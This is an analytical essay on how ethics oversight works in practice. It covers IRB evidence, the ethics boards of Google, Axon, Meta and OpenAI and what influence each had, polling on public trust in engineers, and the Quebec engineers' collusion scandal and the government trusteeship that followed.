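IRBs have provided very little evidence on whether ethics review protects people, even though they have existed for decades. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 16 studies that discussed the quality or effectiveness of IRB decisions, and none defined either term. Researchers instead relied on things they could count, such as whether a board had written policies or a suitable mix of members. In *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) criticized audits and accreditation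 for the same reason, since these check a committee's structure and procedures.

Much of the other criticism concerns delay, cost and inconsistency. *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* lists all three and adds that the United States has no national system to gather evidence on how review affects research.

Charles Lidz and colleagues studied what boards discuss by documenting 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions, and *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises their findings. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of cases. But in half the reviews they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, and in 21 per cent of the studies with more than minimal risk, they did not discuss ways to reduce it. Boards may give consent forms so much attention because the forms are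 easy to correct line by line, though O'Neill thought many patients could not understand them.

None of this means that IRBs don't work. Serious harm in research is too rare for a single university to detect a change in it, and where review is compulsory there is no unreviewed group to compare. Stanford could run a better test using the 1-to-5 concern scores that its panel already uses to decide which applicants must respond. Proposals just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so independent experts could compare the finished projects without knowing which ones the panel had sent back. Forty-one proposals would be too few for this, but several more years of grants might be enough to detect a large effect. The test would miss any changes researchers made while writing the statement, because every applicant writes one.

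There is even less evidence on public confidence. In the Stanford survey, 73 per cent of researchers agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. The survey did not measure whether people outside the university trusted the projects more.

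## Ethics boards inside technology companies

Stanford's reviewers had some leverage because researchers wanted the university's money. With company ethics boards, the firm whose products are under review usually holds the leverage, because it picks the reviewers, pays them and decides what to show them.

### Five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They divide its design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

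A technology company's ethics board could advise the directors, oversee the release of AI models, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles, or serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

A company can set up its ethics board internally or as a separate legal entity. An internal board consists of employees, who find information easily because they know the firm. But senior managers can disband it at any time, and its members may suffer for giving unwelcome advice. An external board's contract with the company can make its decisions binding, but the board still can't force the company to comply, because the most the company faces legally is liability for breach of contract.

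Whoever can appoint or remove an ethics board's members can influence them. The board needs a voting rule, and the company has to say whether the board's decisions bind it. Members of a purely advisory board can still publish their views, resign, or hope that employees and shareholders react. The board also needs money and information, and outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them.

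Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to oppose a binding board, and when they wrote, only Meta had one. The table applies their five choices to four boards and also shows who could overrule each board and whether outsiders could read its advice.

| | Google's council (2019) | Axon's board (to 2022) | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's well-being council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise on AI | Advise on police technology | Rule on posts and, since 2026, some account bans; advise on policy | Advise on healthy use of AI |
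| Legal structure | Outside advisers | Outside advisers, with staff from a New York University project | Separate company that a trust funds | Outside advisers |
| Members | 8 | 11 to 13, by different counts | 21 in late 2025 | 8 |
| Decisions | Advice | Advice, by vote | Binding on cases, advisory on policy | Advice |
| Resources | Four meetings a year planned | $5,000 a year per member, plus $5,000 a meeting | At least $30 million a year | Not public |
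| Who could overrule it | Google | Axon | Nobody on a case, unless the ruling would break the law; Meta on policy | OpenAI |
| Was its advice public? | It never gave any | Partly, in reports | Yes | No |

### Google's eight members

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and closed it about a week later, before its first meeting. Employees had petitioned to remove two controversial members. Much of the anger was about Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and her views on transgender rights. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council.

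Schuett and colleagues conclude that someone with enough time and expertise, often a special formation committee like the one Facebook used, should choose the first members. Better vetting would have alerted Google to the quarrel before the announcement, but might not have settled it. A council that advises on behalf of the wider public probably can't consist only of people Google's staff approve of.

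The council had planned to publish a summary of its discussions, but it gave no advice, so its closure is not evidence of how Google would have treated advice that cost it money. Google's employees, rather than the council, changed the company's mind.

### Axon's drones

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to the police, had an ethics board for about four years and seems to have listened to it for most of that time. According to The Markup (2023), the board's work led the company to ban face recognition on its body cameras, because the board doubted that anyone could introduce it responsibly. The ban could have reduced Axon's sales.

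In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones and other robots. The Policing Project, the New York University group that staffed the board, describes the members' reasoning in *Project ION Key Takeaways*. They worried that the drones might lead police to use force more often, and that departments would deploy them disproportionately against Black people and other marginalised groups. A literature review that the board commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers change how often the police use force. A majority of members thought the safeguards Axon offered could not make up for deeper problems in policing.

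In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, according to the members' statement as AI News quoted it. The police would have used the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun.

A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas, Axon publicly announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other likely targets and surround them with cameras that streamed live video. Nobody had asked the board to consider the drones as a response to mass shootings. The board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup, "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan", referring to Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith. Friedman said the company's operating principles required it to consult the board first.

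Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June and explained why in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon paused the drone project within days, as Government Fleet reported in *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

Later that year Axon set up a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and 7 in Britain. According to Schuett and colleagues, the council comments on only some of Axon's products, with a focus on ethics and racial equity. It can't object to products it doesn't see, so its influence depends heavily on who chooses the ones it reviews.

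In 2023 Axon bought a military drone maker, which isn't the same as arming a drone with a Taser but does show that the company was still interested in drones. Its promise on face recognition also weakened. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The original board's advice seems to have kept face recognition off Axon's cameras for about six years, and the resignations may have stopped one project, but neither bound the company permanently.

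### Two ways to read a resignation

The mass resignation at Axon can look like proof that the board had no power, since members who could have stopped the announcement would not have needed to leave. Resigning also ended their access to the company's plans and let Axon choose their successors. Members can resign in protest only once, and doing so removes the people most willing to object from the board.

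The resignations also informed the public. Few people outside Axon would have heard of the 8–4 vote or the company's promise to consult if the nine members had stayed and complained privately. The digital rights group EFF had urged people to ask Smith hard questions in an online session, and it thanked the members for taking a stand when Axon seemed about to ignore them. In January 2023 the former members published their full report on the project (Policing Project, 2023). In O'Neill's terms, the former members gave outsiders evidence for deciding whether to trust Axon.

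Both readings can be right, since a board can lack authority and still hold useful information.

 

The effect of a resignation then depends on how much members lose by leaving and how freely they can talk. Members of Axon's board earned about $15,000 a year if they attended both official meetings, so they had far less to lose by resigning than the pump engineer would by refusing to sign. They could also publish what they knew. If a company binds its advisers to secrecy, they can still resign, but the public learns only that something went wrong.

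It's harder to say how much the resignations influenced Axon's decision. The pause came amid wide public criticism, and Axon said it had meant its announcement to start a conversation. Members may also have won other changes by privately threatening to resign, which outsiders would never see.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over hate speech in Myanmar and users' data. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. They serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and work part-time, reportedly for a six-figure salary, according to Schuett and colleagues. Meta can't respond to a ruling it dislikes by taking back money it has already committed, according to the Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*,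 but it does decide whether to commit more.

Someone who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask its Oversight Board to review a decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board picks a few, and its ruling binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. The Board can also make recommendations about Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these within 60 days but can reject them. In September 2026, the Board ordered Facebook to take down deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner and made nine nonbinding recommendations, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

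The Board's binding power covers very little of what Meta does. It published just over 200 decisions in five years, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. Meta wrongly removed under 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items posted each quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Even if the true share were a tenth of that and people posted only 100 billion items, Meta would have removed 10 million by mistake in three months. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, told Platformer that it was "a little bit of a fiction" to treat single rulings as very meaningful in themselves. He thought they mattered when the Board linked them to wider problems, which it can do only through advice.

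### How much of the advice Meta follows

The Board and Meta both publish compliance figures, but they count different things.

| Who published it | Share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, annual report for 2024 | 74% of 317 | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does |
| Oversight Board, five-year review | 75% of more than 300 | Described as "implemented" |
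| Oversight Board, website | 60% of more than 250 | Implemented or in progress |
| Meta, March 2026 | 80% of 326 | Meta has committed to implement it or to explore whether it can |

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives the definition of "implemented" behind the 74 per cent figure, which is broad enough to include unfinished work. The five-year review gives almost the same figure, so it probably includes unfinished work too. The figure on the Oversight Board (2024) website looks older, because the total number of recommendations has since passed 300. Meta's own figure of 80 per cent is the least informative, because it includes recommendations that the company is only assessing for feasibility and may never carry out.

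A problem can remain even after a company says it has carried out a board's recommendation. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to build a framework for judging its work on elections and to share the metrics. Meta announced in June 2025 that it had done this, with a framework of eight "pillars". In October 2026, the Board's co-chairs (2026) publicly rebuked Meta over Instagram's removal of an account belonging to the American "No Kings" protest movement and restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president. They complained that Meta still had no public metrics showing how well its enforcement worked.

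The percentages also give every recommendation equal weight. Suppose a board makes 20 recommendations, of which 15 would cost the company almost nothing and 5 would cut its income. If the company adopts only the 15 that cost almost nothing, it can report 75 per cent compliance. Nobody has sorted Meta's responses by cost, so the published figures don't show whether this happened there.

Some of the Oversight Board's advice changed the product. After Meta agreed that a protest slogan against Iran's supreme leader was political speech, Instagram posts containing it rose 29 per cent across the same pages, groups and accounts. Meta also cut decision times by 96 per cent for most items in the queues that give prominent users extra review, so harmful posts from those users stayed up for less time. The Board also credits its advice for Meta telling people, since 2024, which rule a removed post broke.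 Both percentages are before-and-after comparisons, and the number of posts about Iran's leader surely depends on events in Iran. The fall in review times is too large to explain by outside events, although the figures come from Meta.

### When Meta rewrote its rules

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced changes that affected far more posts than the Board had ever judged. Meta began replacing professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write corrections. It also dropped its rules against calling gay people mentally ill or women "household objects or property", and stopped scanning for less severe violations, as The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported.

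Meta's announcement took the Oversight Board by surprise, according to Platformer, yet the Board's first statement welcomed Meta's review of fact-checking. The Board was more critical in April, when it objected in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published nothing about any prior check on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations. That month a divided Board also let Meta leave up two posts that critics considered anti-transgender.

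The Board then studied whether Meta should take Community Notes to other countries. CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026) summarised its March 2026 opinion as finding that the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checkers. In September Meta started testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries and said it wanted them to become its standard way of adding context. The Board again asked Meta to keep fact-checking alongside them, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

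Meta defended the system by citing figures such as its 1.4 million American contributors and more than 50,000 published notes. Mündges (2026) pointed out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is only about one note for every 28 contributors. The ratio is low partly by design, because the system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. But neither figure measures whether the notes correct false beliefs, and the Board could not make Meta find out before it expanded the test.

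The Board's funding raises a further doubt about it. Reporters revealed in November 2025 that Meta had projected $16 billion in revenue for 2024 from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Platformer noted that the Board had made no public response. The law professor Kate Klonick, who has studied the Board since its creation, blamed its funding for the silence, saying that some members would rather not lose "a very nice paycheck". Carozza said instead that the Board had modelled itself on a court and so waited for cases, but he agreed that it should speak more generally.

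The October 2026 statement on elections fits Carozza's explanation a little better, since the co-chairs criticised Meta without waiting for a case. But it is weak evidence about the influence of Meta's funding, because the co-chairs had little reason to fear losing it soon. Meta had extended the Board's funding five months earlier, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

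### OpenAI's committee and council

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors. Since September 2024 it has had the authority, along with the full board, to delay a model's release until the company deals with safety concerns, though the full board could presumably overrule it. On paper this is much stronger than any power Axon's advisers had, because it applies at the moment of release. But the committee deliberates in private, and late in 2025 its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever held up a release.

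OpenAI announced the other body, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, on 14 October 2025. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company said the members' role was to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica.

The council unanimously opposed this "adult mode", and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages had also mistaken minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use the service each week, up to 12 million of them could gain access to adult mode. OpenAI had planned to launch the feature at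 the start of 2026 but postponed it indefinitely, while saying it was still coming.

The council would have wanted the delay but may not have caused it. A 12 per cent error rate would worry a company's lawyers even without advice from psychologists. OpenAI did not publish the council's objection, which The Wall Street Journal revealed. If nobody had leaked it, users would have seen a new feature and a council of experts on the company's website, and might reasonably have assumed that the experts approved.

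Companies can more easily take advice that doesn't threaten a product. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was working with council members and a network of doctors on a "trusted contact" feature, which would let adults name someone for the company to alert if they seemed to need support. The feature may help more people than the delay did, but it is weaker evidence of the council's influence because OpenAI had its own reasons to build it.

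### What would count as success

A product change is the most valuable result, but to judge the board's influence, it must be compared with what the company would have done anyway. Axon's ban on face recognition is fairly good evidence of influence, because the company accepted the board's reasoning and gave up something it could have sold. A delay is useful if the company uses the time to fix the fault. OpenAI's delay of adult mode would meet that standard if the age check misclassifies far fewer than 12 per cent of minors at launch.

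Published dissent gives regulators, customers and staff something to act on, though it doesn't make a product safer by itself. Outsiders can also verify it more easily than private influence. Some influence is never visible, because product teams may drop an idea they expect the board to object to. Stanford's applicants similarly thought up misuses before any panellist had read their proposals.

A company could also keep a board mainly for its reputation, a practice that critics call "ethics washing". The clearest protection is a rule that the board's advice and the company's response both be published, with trade secrets removed. Meta already accepts such a rule, so anyone can debate its compliance figures. If Axon had been required to publish its board's vote before announcing a product, the public could have seen the 8–4 result without nine members resigning. Publication rules restrict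 a company much less than a board veto does, so more companies might agree to them.

### Whether users find these boards legitimate

There is little direct evidence of what users think of Meta's Oversight Board. A Platformer journalist estimated, without a survey, that most people on Facebook and Instagram probably barely know it exists. Scholars have mostly examined the Board's structure. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits it with meaningful independence and real reforms. Ang and Haristya (2024), in *The Governance, Legitimacy and Efficacy of Facebook's Oversight Board*, analyse its arm's-length design. Neither article shows whether users trust Meta more because of the Board.

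In an experiment published in 2022, Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made each one: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People rated the expert panels as more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries. But whether they agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had made it.

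The participants judged a description of a panel, not Meta's actual Board, and had not experienced years of its rulings. Still, the result suggests that any board can do only so much for a company's standing, because people who think a post should have stayed up are likely to resent its removal even when independent experts order it.

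## Public trust in engineers and what moves it

Pollsters have studied trust in engineers much more than trust in company ethics boards, and in Britain engineers score highly. In Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025*, 90 per cent of adults said they trusted engineers to tell the truth. Only nurses scored higher, at 92 per cent, and doctors came third with 85 per cent. Ipsos interviewed 1,022 people by telephone in November 2025 and had not published a newer edition by early December 2026.

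Interviewers read out a list of 28 types of people and ask whether respondents "generally trust them to tell the truth, or not". About 5 per cent said they did not trust engineers, and roughly another 5 per cent were unsure.

### What the question leaves out

Honesty is only one part of trustworthiness. A respondent could have rightly trusted Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer on the Quebec Bridge, to tell the truth, and the bridge would still have fallen. Ipsos doesn't ask whether engineers are good at their jobs or whether what they build is safe. Engineers' high score also doesn't extend to their employers. In the same poll, 31 per cent trusted business leaders, who often decide what engineers work on and when it ships.

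It is also unclear whom people mean by "engineers". IET's *Engineers rank among Britain's most trusted* (2025) cites an estimate that engineers make up about a fifth of the UK workforce, which would be several million people. Only about 230,000 hold a registered title such as Chartered Engineer. Since anyone in Britain may call themselves an engineer, one respondent may think of a bridge designer and another of a boiler repairer.

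The IET, a professional body for engineers, has worked with Ipsos for seven years to keep engineers on the list. It called the 2025 result a strong endorsement of the profession's integrity. The IET has an interest in a good score, but that probably doesn't distort the figure, because Ipsos asks the same question about every group. However, the result also covers many people whom no professional body has examined.

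For the same reason, licensing cannot be the main cause of Britain's high score. Some respondents may trust engineers partly because they wrongly believe that engineers must be licensed by law, but Ipsos did not ask about that.

### Why the British score rises and falls

Trust scores for the three professions that were most trusted in 2025 have tended to move together. Engineering Council's *Engineers rated as one of Britain's top five most trusted professions* (2023) gives the 2020 and 2023 scores, and The Engineer's *Poll finds engineers are Britain's second most trusted profession* (2024) gives the 2024 scores.

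| Year | Engineers | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 89% | – | – |
| 2023 | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| 2024 | 90% | 94% | 88% |
| 2025 | 90% | 92% | 85% |

The five-point rise for engineers between 2023 and 2024 is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of about a thousand. But nurses gained six points and doctors three in the same year, so the same cause probably lifted all three, perhaps a change in public mood or some difference in how the interviews went. Crediting the rise to anything engineers did would be a mistake.

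The Grenfell Tower Inquiry published its severe findings about the construction industry in September 2024. Ipsos conducted its 2024 poll the following month, and engineers scored higher than the year before. The inquiry blamed many parties, so the public may never have connected the fire with engineers in general, and a scandal lowers a profession's score only if people associate it with that profession.

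The poll's question can detect a sharp loss of trust. The share of Britons who trusted the police to tell the truth fell eleven percentage points in the year to November 2025, to 51 per cent, the lowest since the poll began in 1983.

Trust in engineers also depends less on politics than trust in some other experts. It ranged from 88 per cent among Reform UK supporters to 95 per cent among Labour and Conservative supporters, while the range was 68 to 93 per cent for scientists and 60 to 91 per cent for judges. Reform UK supporters trusted engineers at this rate even though their average trust across all the groups was 44 per cent, against 52 per cent for the whole sample (Ipsos, 2025). One possible reason is that engineers are rarely involved publicly in political disputes. If so, that trust might not survive a dispute centred on engineers.

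### AI chatbots and tech entrepreneurs

In 2026 Ipsos added AI to a separate survey of 31 countries. The sample was 23,537 adults, all online (Voronoi's *Ranked*, 2026). On average, 23 per cent found AI chatbots trustworthy and 40 per cent found them untrustworthy (Ipsos, 2026). In nine countries, all English-speaking or European, a majority found them untrustworthy.

Tech entrepreneurs did better. On average, 31 per cent of people found them trustworthy and 25 per cent did not, which put them ninth of 22 groups and ahead of business leaders in general, at 24 per cent. In the United States, home of many of the best-known tech entrepreneurs, 22 per cent found them trustworthy and 38 per cent untrustworthy. But teachers, doctors, scientists and soldiers were the only groups that a majority of Americans trusted, according to Ipsos' *Professions Americans do and don't trust* (2026).

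These figures can't safely be compared with the 90 per cent for British engineers, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. Doctors came top of the international list with only 58 per cent, while 85 per cent of Britons trusted doctors to tell the truth. The two international figures for chatbots add up to 63 per cent, so more than a third of people chose neither side, whereas the British question pushes people towards a yes or a no.

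The international figures also leave out the people who design, train and test AI systems, covering only chatbots and tech entrepreneurs. The public might view these practitioners with the goodwill that Britons feel towards engineers or the suspicion that Americans feel towards tech entrepreneurs. Having "engineer" in their job title, as some of them do, doesn't guarantee the goodwill.

### A scandal in Quebec

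Engineers in Quebec lost a good deal of public trust even though they had most of the institutions that British engineers lack. Quebec's *Loi sur les ingénieurs* defines an engineer as a member of the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, so membership is compulsory and the title is protected. The order had about 60,000 members in 2014. Quebec law makes protecting the public the order's main function. Its Office of the Syndic investigates members, and a disciplinary council can strike them off the roll.

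In the early 2010s a public inquiry under Justice France Charbonneau, usually called the Charbonneau Commission, examined how public bodies awarded construction contracts and exposed collusion in which consulting engineers had taken part. According to HEC Montréal, a business school, the media covered the scandal daily, and people lumped engineers in general together with those who had confessed.

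Two disciplinary notices that the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2018) published in its magazine illustrate the conduct involved. An engineer who ran infrastructure work at a consulting firm's office in Laval, near Montreal, tolerated or joined a system in 2008 and 2009 in which firms that were supposed to compete agreed in advance who would get each contract. A vice-president of the same firm also knew of a kickback scheme that benefited a political party or its representatives.

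NSPE's old ban on competitive bidding had a similar effect on clients, but NSPE at least published the rule. The Quebec arrangements were secret, so clients could not object to them.

*Ipsos survey shows improvement trend in the image of engineers* (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, 2014) reports the results of polls of Quebecers that Ipsos conducted for the order before and during the scandal. The share with a favourable opinion of engineers fell from 87 per cent in 2011 to 72 per cent in 2013, and was still 72 per cent in May 2014, when Ipsos questioned 767 people online. If the earlier samples were of similar size, chance could easily explain a change of three or four points, but not one of 15.

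Quebecers' view of engineers' competence, by contrast, recovered from 66 to 72 per cent between 2013 and 2014, which the order described as the level from before the commission began its work. That might be because the commission was investigating rigged contracts rather than unsafe structures. An engineer who helps rig contracts can still design a sound overpass, and after the initial shock people may have regained confidence in engineers' competence while keeping their lower opinion of engineers' honesty. A six-point change in polls of this size is probably real, though the evidence for it is much weaker than for the 15-point fall.

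The order paid for the poll and chose how to present it. In its headline, it described an "improvement trend" in engineers' image, although favourable opinion had not improved. But it also published the unflattering numbers, including the 15-point fall.

Part of that fall was a correction. The contract-sharing described in the disciplinary notices took place between 2002 and 2009, so many of the 87 per cent of Quebecers who thought well of engineers in 2011 did not know about it. O'Neill would count their trust as misplaced, and the public was no worse off for losing it. Some of the new distrust was presumably misplaced too, since it extended to engineers who had never bid for a public contract.

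The 2011 figure may not be a clean starting point either. The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Rétablir le lien de confiance et répondre à l'évolution de la profession* presented a strategic plan for 2010 to 2015 that already aimed to restore public trust. The order's leaders evidently thought trust had declined before the polls showed it.

### Whom the order was for

In 2014, 54 per cent of respondents thought the order's mission was to protect engineers, down from 61 per cent in 2011, and 31 per cent thought it was to protect consulting firms, down from 41 per cent. Both views were legally wrong, so the public came to understand the order's purpose somewhat better while its opinion of engineers fell. Evidently, knowing that a regulator exists to protect the public is not enough to make people think well of the professionals it regulates.

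Respondents who believed that the order served engineers had some grounds for it. In *Les invisibles et les inaudibles de l'ingénierie*, Daoust (2024) summarises the philosopher Luc Bégin's account of how Quebec's watchdogs failed between 2000 and 2015. According to Bégin, groups inside the order attached no importance to protecting the public and blocked several attempts to strengthen safeguards against incompetence and dishonesty. He thought they would have supported those measures if they had understood the order's purpose. That is a generous reading, because members who paid the order's fees and might face its investigators had a reason to prefer a weak regulator. Daoust adds that a regulator's control over its members is purely theoretical if it doesn't set aside money to investigate them.

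Ipsos also asked what would restore confidence, and 74 per cent called publicising disciplinary action effective, while 71 per cent said the same of prevention. For supervising engineers day to day, 66 per cent favoured checks on competence and 62 per cent training.

The 74 per cent figure is a good argument for publishing disciplinary decisions, but it measures what people believe would reassure them, which may not be what actually reassures them. A reader who learns that a vice-president knew about kickbacks to a political party might feel reassured that the order acted, or might wonder how many others it missed. Only an experiment that shows such notices to some people and not to others could settle whether they reassure people.

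### Discipline that came late

In May 2013 the order promised reforms. It introduced new ethics training and set up a unit in the Office of the Syndic to investigate collusion, corruption and political contributions. It also began developing an audit programme for the business practices of consulting engineering firms, with government departments and agencies as observers. A year later favourable opinion had not changed, though a year is a short time for such reforms to have effects the public could notice.

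By October 2017 the Office of the Syndic had carried out hundreds of investigations into corruption and collusion, according to Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Projet de loi 107* (2017). In the two Laval cases, the disciplinary council found the men guilty in February 2018, about nine years after the last of the conduct. It struck the infrastructure engineer off for three periods of 11 months and the vice-president for six periods of 20 months, but the periods ran concurrently, so the men were struck off for 11 and 20 months in total. Missouri took four and a half years to revoke the licences of the Hyatt Regency engineers, and those revocations had no fixed end.

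Nine years is too late to protect the clients who overpaid, and may be too late to help the profession's reputation. The public had already learned about the collusion from the commission. The order published its notices years later in a magazine for engineers, so the 74 per cent who wanted to hear about disciplinary action may seldom have seen them.

Counting removals from the roll would not have helped them much to estimate how many members had rigged bids. Daoust reports that in 2013–14 the order struck off 720 engineers for failing to meet its continuing education rules. That was about one member in 80.

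The order can also limit an engineer's right to practise in a single field, such as fire protection or building foundations, and leave the rest of the permit alone. Two of the engineers listed in the same issue of the magazine could regain the right to practise in their field after completing supervised work and courses. This partly fixes the weakness that Cooper's case exposed, because it lets a regulator judge competence for a kind of work as well as competence in general.

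### The government takes control

On 6 July 2016 the Quebec government put the order into trusteeship, for reasons set out in Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 689-2016* (2016). The commission's work had revealed problems in how the order supervised its members and governed itself. The Office des professions, the government body that oversees all the professional orders, then appointed two reviewers. They reported in January 2015 that people inside the order disagreed about how to protect the public and how much to spend on it. The Office had worked with the order on reforms since April 2015, but major problems persisted. The government concluded that the order could not fulfil its legal duties to protect the public and supervise its members.

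The government appointed a lawyer, an engineer and an accountant as administrators, who decided by majority. The order's elected board stayed in place, but its resolutions needed the administrators' approval unless they waived that requirement. They could also propose a resolution and adopt it themselves if the board did not do so by a deadline they set. Thin finances were one of the reasons for the takeover, but the order had to pay each administrator $150 an hour for up to 35 hours a week, or about $819,000 a year if all three worked the maximum.

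The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2016) said it was "disappointed with this decision" but respected it, and its new president pointed to a year of cooperation and results. Outside experts Allaire and Nadeau (2016) saw a wider failure. Their paper, *La « protection du public », un principe négligé?*, discussed the collusion accusations alongside troubles at Quebec's bar and a dispute over medical specialists' pay, and argued that independent members should play a larger part in running professional orders.

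The Quebec government ended its trusteeship of the province's engineering order on 20 February 2019, after more than two and a half years, because it judged that the order's situation no longer justified trusteeship (Gazette officielle du Québec, *Décret 50-2019*, 2019). Quebec's engineers regulate themselves, but the government can step in if they do it badly. This safeguard worked slowly, but ACM and IEEE have nothing similar.

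### Later polls

Several polls since 2014 give evidence of how far public trust in Quebec's engineers recovered, but their questions differed, so combining the results into one trend line would be misleading.

| Date | Who paid for the poll | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, 2013, 2014 | The order | Favourable opinion of engineers | 87%, 72%, 72% |
| December 2016 | Engineers Canada | Net trust in engineers | 52 in Quebec, 59 nationally |
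| 2019, 2021 | The order's own report | Favourable opinion of the profession | 83%, 87% |
| March 2025 | The order | Trust in engineers to ensure the quality of public infrastructure | 68% |

The 2016 poll is the most useful for comparison because it covered the whole country. Engineers Canada, the national organisation of the provincial and territorial regulators, commissioned it about six months into the trusteeship and excluded people with an engineering licence. Ingénieurs Canada's *Perceptions du public à l'égard des ingénieurs et du génie* (2017) reports net scores, the share of people who agreed with a description minus the share who disagreed.

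| Net score for engineers | Quebec | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Technically competent | 78 | 80 |
| Rigorous professional standards | 66 | 77 |
| Ethical values matter to them | 27 | 45 |
| Driven by profit | 53 | 44 |

Quebecers rated engineers' technical competence almost as highly as other Canadians did, but were much less convinced of their ethics. This fits the 2014 poll, in which perceived competence had recovered and general opinion had not. Only 288 respondents were from Quebec, so much of the seven-point gap in net trust could be due to chance, but the 18-point gap on ethics is too large to explain that way.

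The scandal may not explain the whole gap, though. Engineers in the Prairie provinces scored 34 on ethics and those in Alberta 38, not far above Quebec, and the Charbonneau Commission had nothing to do with either. Most Quebecers probably read the questions in French, and translation can change how people answer. Nobody had asked these questions in Quebec before the scandal in a way that would show whether the gap already existed.

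Trust in engineers was more strongly associated with knowing engineers than with province. Among Canadians who said they knew engineers very well, 83 per cent trusted them, against 37 per cent of those who did not know them at all. Only 9 per cent of the latter group distrusted engineers, while 45 per cent neither trusted nor distrusted them. Nurses, electricians and lawyers also scored better among people who knew them well, so the pattern is not particular to engineers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already respect a profession may be more likely to befriend or hire its members. Knowing an engineer personally also does not help people judge engineering work such as a dam.

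Léger's March 2025 poll of 1,083 Quebecers, *Opinions à l'égard des infrastructures au Québec*, found that 68 per cent trusted engineers to ensure the quality of public infrastructure, but only 47 per cent trusted the managers of engineering consulting firms. Many of those managers are presumably engineers. The collusion took place in consulting firms, so people may have learned to blame the business more than the profession, or they may just trust managers less, as Britons trust business leaders less than engineers.

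Léger also asked how satisfied Quebecers were with their infrastructure. Roads averaged 4.5 out of 10, the lowest score of the ten kinds of infrastructure listed, yet two thirds of Quebecers still trust engineers on quality. Perhaps they blame potholes on budgets and politicians; only 35 per cent trusted provincial politicians on the same question. People's experience of a product, good or bad, therefore doesn't directly determine the reputation of those who designed it.

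### Why trust came back

The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2022) reported that favourable opinion of the profession rose from 83 per cent in 2019 to 87 per cent in 2021. Trust in the order's supervision of engineers rose from 68 to 78 per cent. The 87 per cent matches the figure for 2011, so opinion of engineers may have fully recovered. But it isn't clear that the order asked the same question in the same way, and a change of wording can move the result by several points.

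Leaders of the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec credit their reforms for the apparent recovery in public confidence. Government administrators were still supervising the board when the leaders said, in the order's *Rapport annuel 2017-2018*, that confidence had returned. In April 2019, the order also replaced its training period for new engineers with a programme that assesses candidates' technical and professional skills (*Candidat à la profession d'ingénieur (CPI)*, 2019).

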